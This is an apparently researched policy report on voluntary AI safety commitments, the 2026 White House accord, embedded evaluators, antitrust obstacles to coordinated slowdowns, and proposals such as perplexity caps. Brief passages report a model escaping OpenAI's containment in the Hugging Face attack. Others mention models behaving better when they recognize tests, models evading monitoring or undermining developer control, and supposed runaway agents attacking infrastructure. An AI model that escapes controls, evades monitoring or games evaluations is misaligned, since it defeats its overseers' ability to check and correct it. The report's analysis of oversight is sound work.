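The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it did not apply to a company's next model if that model merely matched GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. This time xAI signed, as did companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level, but companies could decide for themselves where to set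 it.

By the spring of 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. xAI had only a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published its first safety report on the model weeks later. In August, 60 British legislators accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google denied it, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

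### How well companies kept the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on the eight commitments using 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for each question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about 76% of the answers. The whole team settled the rest.

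The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed less than six months before the cutoff.

Companies did worst at protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92%, was for labeling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies didn't make models that produce either and got those points automatically.

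A high score doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were closer to the commitments.

The scores also measure disclosure more directly than safety. A company that guards its model weights well but doesn't say how gets a zero, even though publishing its methods could help a thief. Conversely, Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. A company could raise its score fairly cheaply by hiring people to write documents, much as chemical companies in Responsible Care could comply with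 its codes without polluting less.

The Future of Life Institute asks experts to grade developers, and the experts can mark down an impressive document that a company does little to back up. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest grade, a C+, in its December 2025 index, and xAI failed in the summer 2026 index. But these experts also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish.

Four of the accord's six signatories let an outsider assess them months before they promised to. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the access included the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer.

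### The industry's own body

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum is a nonprofit industry association that publishes technical reports on how to test models and write safety frameworks. Its members also share information about threats and about flaws in their models.

These six companies had the six highest scores in the study of the White House commitments. They averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Forum membership could earn a company a point, because the study gave one for belonging to a body that shared information about risks, but that point was worth only 3.3 percentage points, about a tenth of the gap. The members are also some of the richest companies in the industry, with the most staff to do safety work and write about it, so the Forum may have contributed little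 to their scores.

The Forum can't do for AI what INPO does for nuclear power, because it doesn't inspect its members' offices or rate them against one another, and no regulator backs it with the power to shut down a model. It helps companies learn how to keep promises they want to keep, but does little to deter a company that has decided to break one.

### When a promise becomes expensive

Anthropic's safety policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to study the most advanced models.

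The five-firm example supports this reasoning, since a developer that slows down alone loses even if it keeps the entire benefit. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. Its critics reply that the pledge had helped the company win trust and recruit people who cared about safety, and that Anthropic dropped it just as models were becoming powerful enough for it to matter. A pledge to stop offers little protection if the company drops it once stopping would hurt its business.

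OpenAI had loosened its own policy in April 2025, saying it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Neither company necessarily broke its promise to the other Seoul signatories, because the Seoul text let each company write its own framework.

Anthropic did keep a commitment to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and to have outsiders review some of them. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on AI automating AI research. METR reports that a member of its staff also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had in effect replaced a promise to stop with a promise to explain itself. Outsiders can check the new kind of promise much more easily, but it doesn't oblige the company to act on what they find.

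Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model shows that a developer can slow down without a pledge. But Anthropic itself chose when to delay and for how long, and it was equally free not to delay.

### What the accord adds, step by step

The accord has four steps, and most of them describe things that at least some of the signatories were already doing.

| Step | Already practice | What is new | What outsiders can check | By early December 2026 |
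|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Leading developers had them | Minimum standards at all six companies | Whether a company publishes a plan | Plan due 31 December, standards 31 January |
| Internal team | Leading developers had safety staff | A team responsible for checking the controls | Whether the company says who is on it | Due 31 December |
| Outside auditor | METR had assessed four of the six | All six must hire one | The auditor's name and anything it publishes | Anthropic and OpenAI have named evaluators; deadline 31 December |
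| Board committee | OpenAI had one for safety | Auditors report to it | Who sits on it | Companies "aim" for a meeting by 31 January |

Having controls doesn't guarantee that they work. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that OpenAI already had a mechanism to keep the model behind the Hugging Face attack off the internet, and the model got around it. The January deadline is for "minimum internal standards", and each company can set its own minimum, so even a poor standard would meet the deadline.

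A board committee has no more power than the board itself. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors, so a committee there could warn him, which has some value, but it couldn't overrule him for long.

After studying the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that future ones be precise, suited to each company's business and open to public verification. The accord does better on precision now that it has dates, which the 2023 commitments mostly lacked. It does less well on the other two, because Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, signed the same text as Anthropic, and none of the four steps requires a company to publish a progress report.

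The government hasn't filled this gap. Its AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) but didn't agree on dates with the companies until December. Stan notes that the deadlines came from a White House statement posted on X. Journalists can at least ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

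The outside auditor is the most promising of the four steps. The two companies that have gone furthest with it had made stronger promises of their own in September, when Dario Amodei and Sam Altman pledged to admit embedded evaluators with access like an employee's.

Evaluators need this access because a test of the finished model comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Apollo Research is paid to do this kind of work, so it gains if companies agree, but the Hugging Face attack is a good example of its point.

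Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture already had a business partnership with Anthropic to help its clients use Claude, which makes it an awkward choice of evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better. No such fund exists, so for now Anthropic may have to pay for its own evaluator or go without one.

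METR is a more independent choice. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) linked the arrangement to both Amodei's commitment and the accord. Syzov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for InternetUA, reported that Anthropic gave up any right to block METR's reports but can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how it designs its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

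An early test came three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which was one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

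That is a reasonable fear, and it will keep coming up. If a company finds a way to speed up AI research, the public needs to see the evidence to judge the danger, but rivals would like to use the same evidence to copy the method. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgment of the redacted evidence, much of which METR says could be read in more than one way.

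OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside organizations:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine the company's control over them.
- METR will look for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train.
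- Transluce, a research lab, will carry out the fourth assessment.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a six-person Apollo team will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team can access only what its assessment requires, and it can publicly explain the limits of its work. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. The rule for conversations is stricter. If an employee tells Apollo something worrying, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but it could have trouble quoting an employee who has a concern and no documents to support it.

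Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of partners but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI said it was living up to the accord, which Mowshowitz thinks is plausibly true, but didn't mention the pledge. A drawback of joint promises with modest terms is that a company that has promised more on its own can fall back to the common standard and still report that it kept its word. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's work looks much like an ordinary contract, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

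The arrangements at both companies still clearly improve on those of 2023, when signatories could decide for themselves whether they had complied. But none of the terms described here requires either company to delay a model because an evaluator objects. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. INPO's inspectors had the same problem at Peach Bottom until the federal regulator closed the plant.

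### How long people keep watching, and what a law adds

Voluntary promises rely on somebody noticing when a company breaks them, and the record so far is discouraging. *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories of the White House commitments about their progress after a year, and six replied. Wang and colleagues published the first comprehensive scoring in August 2025, two years after the signing. By then, the president who had secured the commitments had left office and GPT-4 was an old model.

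More people are watching now. Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down, started around the time of the accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). AI also became a higher priority for voters during the autumn. But the accord's first real test comes in the winter after an election, when candidates have stopped talking about data centers. The test concerns internal standards and board meetings, which few voters will read about.

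In the five-firm example, companies keep their promises only if cheating has more than about a 22% chance of leading to a law. If public attention fades and that chance drops from 30% to 15%, companies do better by cheating, even though their models are as dangerous as before.

Specialists can keep watching after the public has lost interest. Newspapers and regulators can then use the specialists' findings, as happened when the Federal Trade Commission shamed game shops into checking customers' ages through repeated undercover surveys. METR's reports could put similar pressure on AI developers, provided the companies keep giving METR access.

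A law can make a duty outlast the next election or change of strategy. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it breaks its own published safety framework. New York's penalties can reach $3 million, according to *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, a commentary newsletter. These sums are small for a frontier developer, but a state attorney general can also demand documents from a company and sue it, which no signatory of the accord can do to another.

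A law can also bind companies that refuse to make promises. Developers of general-purpose models can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the act.

The federal government has no such backstop. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reported in June that the administration was relying on voluntary cooperation instead of mandatory safety requirements, and the accord continued that approach. State laws fill only part of the gap, because California lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. California's law had been in force for more than a month when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and the law did not prevent the change.

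## What stops rival developers from agreeing on binding limits?

The White House accord and the three state laws on frontier models don't limit how capable a developer may make its next model. Leading figures at Anthropic and OpenAI now say they want such limits. The companies can't simply settle the terms between themselves, because an agreement among competitors to slow down may be illegal. A company can slow down alone, but that does little if others carry on. Meta rejects the idea, and American rules don't bind developers in China.

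### Is it legal to slow down together?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal almost automatically, such as those to fix prices or hold back output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it.

If OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their next models until March, customers would wait longer for better products, which looks a lot like restricting output. If they agreed instead on a common test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, each could still release whatever it liked, and customers could compare the results. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to the shared test and allow it, unless the companies used it to shut out a rival.

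Customers sued within days of the executives' September calls for a slowdown. Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026) reports that four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action. They argue that the developers illegally agreed to slow AI down and made paid subscriptions less valuable. But Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules. American courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

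To win, the subscribers have to prove an agreement. Companies that reach the same decision independently don't break the Sherman Act, even if they watch one another closely. Developers are therefore safest in court when they act in parallel without agreeing to. They would find a joint promise to slow down harder to abandon, but it would also be much easier to sue over. The accord probably avoids this problem because its four steps don't restrict when a company may release a model.

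AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

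Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption too, but many would welcome official guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects anonymous answers from experts chosen by the Chamber, a business lobby. The most common view was that existing law can handle genuine safety work and the agencies should explain how they will apply it. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competition. Another thought companies needed either guidance or an exemption before coordinating explicitly.

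The Justice Department could give guidance in a business review letter. A company describes its plan, and the department says whether it currently intends to sue. Such a letter would reassure developers that want to share tests, but it wouldn't stop private lawsuits like the subscribers' case.

A good motive may not help developers in court either. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. One of the Chamber's experts thinks this ruling arguably prevents judges from weighing safety against harm to competition.

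The experts who see no need for an antitrust exemption are probably right about shared tests and incident reports. Their view is less convincing for a joint slowdown, which restricts competition on purpose. But Congress could order every developer to slow down without granting an exemption, since companies that obey a law don't need an agreement with one another. Legislators, rather than the companies, would then set the terms. Public hostility makes such a law easier to pass and an exemption harder, because few politicians want to defend letting unpopular companies hold back products together.

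### What one developer can achieve alone

Anthropic can slow itself down without any legal risk, and it has started to. In November it postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

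The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modeled how much Anthropic would delay dangerous capabilities by postponing pretraining from November to January. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median delay of only 2 to 3 days. The calculation assumes that research and development continue during the postponement. Anthropic's researchers can keep inventing better training methods and apply them in January, so the new model arrives late but is better than the one they would have trained in November. Only work that needs the new model falls behind. On these figures, Anthropic has to postpone pretraining by two or three weeks for each day it delays dangerous capabilities.

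Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The estimate also depends on a forecast of how quickly AI will speed up its own development, which nobody can check yet. Anthropic said the delay was mainly for security and alignment. Six weeks is a long time for a team trying to prevent model theft, so the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would without it.

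Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also uses the AI Futures Project's model, but estimates the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

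| Measure | What it postpones | Median or central estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
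| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A waiting period has more effect than a single delay because it applies again to every new model. Its effect is still small, since researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hoped in September to gain "an extra year or two", and Gould and Bostock point out that four months is far short of that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

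The best argument for moving first is that others may follow. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading developer stop its capabilities research, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume if nobody joins. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with four rivals.

The five-firm example shows why a time limit helps. A developer that slows down alone loses 12 and gains 2 as its share of the benefit, so it ends up 10 behind. If all five slow down, each comes out 6 ahead. Before starting, a developer would therefore need to believe there was at least a 62.5% chance that the others would follow. If it gives up after a quarter of the time because the others haven't followed, it loses only 2.5, so it needs a chance of just over 29%.

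Irving also doubts that it is any easier to get a company to promise to pause only if its rivals do. The company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and companies don't often act on such evidence.

Amodei (2026) thinks good practices spread through recruiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could work well for embedded evaluators, who cost little compared with a training run. Recruiting is a weaker reason to expect rivals to copy a delay, because a company that keeps training can offer recruits a chance to work on the most advanced model.

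Investors at least didn't punish Anthropic for its announcement. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026) in the technology newsletter *AI*. But a 14-day wait does the company little harm, so the rise is almost no evidence of how investors would react to a year-long delay.

### Companies that don't want to join

Mark Zuckerberg signed the accord for Meta but opposes a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, has promised to support international work on when development should slow or stop. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compared the policy proposals of five large developers and found that they disagree most about slowing down.

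| Company | Who would examine new models | Could the government hold one back? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency | Yes, if the risk of catastrophe is significant |
| OpenAI | An existing federal center, with more resources | Not addressed |
| Google | An industry-funded body under government supervision | Developers would certify their own models |
| Microsoft (2023 proposal) | A new licensing body | Yes, by refusing a license |
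| Meta | Government experts, while training is under way | No review before release |

Zuckerberg argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month." He would instead give the government partly trained models and lend it technical staff. Officials would learn about dangers early under this plan, but they would have no power to act on them.

One large holdout can undo a slowdown. If four of the five developers in the example slow down, each is 4 better off than if they had kept racing, until customers start moving to the fifth, which has the newest model. If each of the four loses more than 4 this way, slowing down leaves them all worse off.

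The obvious solution is a law, which would bind Meta whether or not Zuckerberg agreed. But Meta would have strong reasons to fight the bill, and Google's and OpenAI's proposals give legislators milder alternatives. Public pressure has little effect on which version they pick, since few voters know whether a bill lets developers certify their own models or has an agency do it.

Limits are harder to enforce on open-weight models because anybody can download the published weights, alter them and run the model privately. A regulator can order OpenAI to switch off ChatGPT, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Any binding limit would therefore have to apply before publication, and companies that depend on open models would resist it. In July, Google joined a statement supporting open models.

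A limit on only the most advanced models would not affect most open models at first. But other developers keep improving their models, and after a year or two many would reach the same limit. The rule would then have to cover companies that had no part in writing it, some of them outside the United States.

### Whether China makes a slowdown pointless

Neither Chinese developers nor the Chinese government answers to American voters. Fauchet (2026) argues in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them, and that American guardrails would be little more than symbolic if China and Europe followed different rules.

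Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead to be somewhat cautious. He estimates the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If the lead is nine months, and American developers lose three months to safety work while Chinese developers don't slow down, it shrinks to six months.

Slowing American AI development might also slow China's. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies would have less advanced methods to steal and less capable American models to distill, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If this delayed Chinese developers by one month, the American lead in the example would be seven months instead of six. The argument is sound, but it becomes weaker as Chinese developers rely more on their own research.

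The value of the American lead depends on how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make a great difference. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, more than any American lead could provide, and would therefore pause AI development now and try hard for a deal with China. If negotiations failed, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

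In September, the American and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which Amodei describes as a reporting hotline, but it doesn't limit what either country may build. It could be useful in an emergency. If runaway AI agents attacked a Chinese power company from American servers, officials in Washington could explain that the attack wasn't deliberate.

A hotline could still be a first step. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the first SALT agreements limiting nuclear weapons nine years later. At the pace Amodei describes, nine years is far too long for AI. Anthropic has suggested a treaty modeled on SALT to slow recursive self-improvement, Pielemeier and colleagues report. Such a treaty would be harder to verify than a missile treaty, because inspectors can count silos by satellite, but a developer can change how it trains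 a model without any sign outside the building.

Americans can influence their own government's side of this. Amodei supports three bills on China's access to advanced chips, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Tighter controls would widen the American lead, leaving more time for a slowdown, but they could also make China less willing to cooperate. They would also hurt Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei on this issue all year, as Parekh notes. Public concern about AI gives politicians some reason to pass such bills, but less reason to negotiate with Beijing, which Trump has already declined to do on AI safety. Many voters who want slower AI would probably also dislike China getting ahead.

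### Are the big developers writing rules to suit themselves?

Regulatory capture occurs when regulated firms shape the rules to serve their own interests. In AI, critics accuse large developers of frightening the public and then offering to help write rules that only large developers can afford to follow. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that people had accused Anthropic of this when it asked for regulation.

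A fixed compliance cost can protect large AI developers from smaller rivals. Suppose a law requires an audit that costs $5 million a year. A developer with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.05% of it, but a rival with $50 million pays 10%. The law would protect the large developer from competition even if its requirements were sensible. Public fear would make such a law easier to pass, because voters who want something done about AI seldom ask whether smaller developers can afford to comply.

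Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. New York's law, for example, applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for which the same audit would cost at most 1% of revenue. A small company can still build a dangerous model, but building one of the most capable models would require a great deal of money for computing power.

Large developers also aren't very united. Meta is one of the richest, and it opposes the rules that are supposed to protect it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants states to remain free to go beyond federal law in most areas, and he says that obeying an AI law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A developer trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite on both points, to limit its exposure to state laws and lawsuits. Amodei may still be acting in Anthropic's interest, since the company may expect to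 meet strict standards more cheaply than its rivals.

A shared limit on model capabilities would work against the leading developer, at least at first, because it would reach the limit first and have to stop while its rivals had time to catch up. A limit is therefore a poor way for a company to shield itself from competition, though companies with the most customers and data centers would keep those advantages while the limit was in force.

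Capture can also make rules too weak. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, worries about rules that let a developer proceed once it has argued convincingly that its model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make that argument soundly for a very capable model, so auditors would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects developers to carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

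This second kind of capture fits the American record better. Developers persuaded California and New York to drop the strictest parts of bills that applied to large developers, rather than to impose heavy burdens that would drive out small rivals. People who distrust AI companies may therefore be guarding against the wrong kind of capture if they oppose a strict law because Anthropic supports it.

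### Two plans for binding limits

Amodei's second essay outlines a federal law with five parts:

1. Risk assessment. A developer assesses a frontier model each time it starts training one or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Testing and audits. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, test frontier models.
3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier developer has to admit them.
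4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. Pacing the frontier. The government can block the training or release of a model whose abilities have outgrown its safeguards.

The law would require every developer to do three things that Anthropic already does in some form. It would also let officials stop a model even while it is in use only inside the company, which no developer has promised to allow. Amodei wants a clear administrative process for such decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret. Lifland supports the power but expects bitter disputes over it, because the science of assessing risk is still poor.

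In an essay on 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits on their models. They would promise not to go past a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Sam Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should begin.

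The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower score. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, usually called loss. Its models' loss has fallen from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. A single number is attractive because an auditor can check it without judging whether a company's safety argument is convincing.

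Perplexity is hard to compare between companies because their models divide text into pieces, called tokens, in different ways. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give a certain word a one-in-16 chance. The first treats the word as one token and has a perplexity of 16. The second splits it into two tokens, gives each a one-in-four chance, and has a perplexity of 4. The models predict the word equally well, but the second looks much closer to the limit. An independent body could correct for this by scoring every model on the same texts and calculating perplexity per character instead of per token.

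Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures in return. But Kaplan (2026) objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss ignores what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

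Kaplan also objects that developers could make the number look worse without making the model weaker, and that they might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its skill at evading monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a developer could game a perplexity limit. A model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss subtler tricks. Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers would keep discovering better methods while held at the limit, and that one that broke its promise could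 then use all of those methods to advance very quickly. They still think the limit would do more good than harm, provided that a reasonable outsider judged whether companies complied.

An alternative is to limit the inputs to AI research instead of its outputs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies move most of their computing power away from making models more capable, and that auditors verify how they use it. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would gain a year, about three times what a 60-day wait would gain. Companies could use the freed computing power to serve customers or study safety, so they would keep some of the income that a pause would cost them.

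### What each plan needs from government

| | Amodei's law | Pachocki's common limits |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Congress passes a bill | Developers agree on a measure and a limit |
| Antitrust | No agreement between companies needed | Guidance or an exemption, unless a law sets the limit |
| Who judges compliance | An agency and licensed testers | Not yet decided |
| Companies that refuse | The law binds them | Free to carry on |
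| Foreign developers | Needs agreements with other governments | Same |

Public pressure could help Amodei's plan most at the beginning. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and calls for restrictions on AI are growing, as Lotz reports. Angry voters can help get a bill introduced, but they can't do much to keep the fourth and fifth parts in it. Companies will fight those parts hardest because only those parts would slow a developer down. Congress would also need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto by Trump.

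Pachocki's plan could start sooner, because developers can publish their scores or individually adopt a limit without a new law. Kaplan's reply shows that rivals will share at least some of this information when one of them goes first. But if they negotiate a common limit, they will want assurance from antitrust officials, who work for an administration that has already called the developers' request moat-digging. Public anger at AI companies is more likely to reinforce that position than to change it.

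Both plans need experts who know how to test frontier models and don't work for the companies that make them. Voters can push Congress to fund an agency of such experts, and higher salaries would help it compete for staff. But hiring and training them would take time, and Amodei fears that AI agents could cause serious damage within a year.
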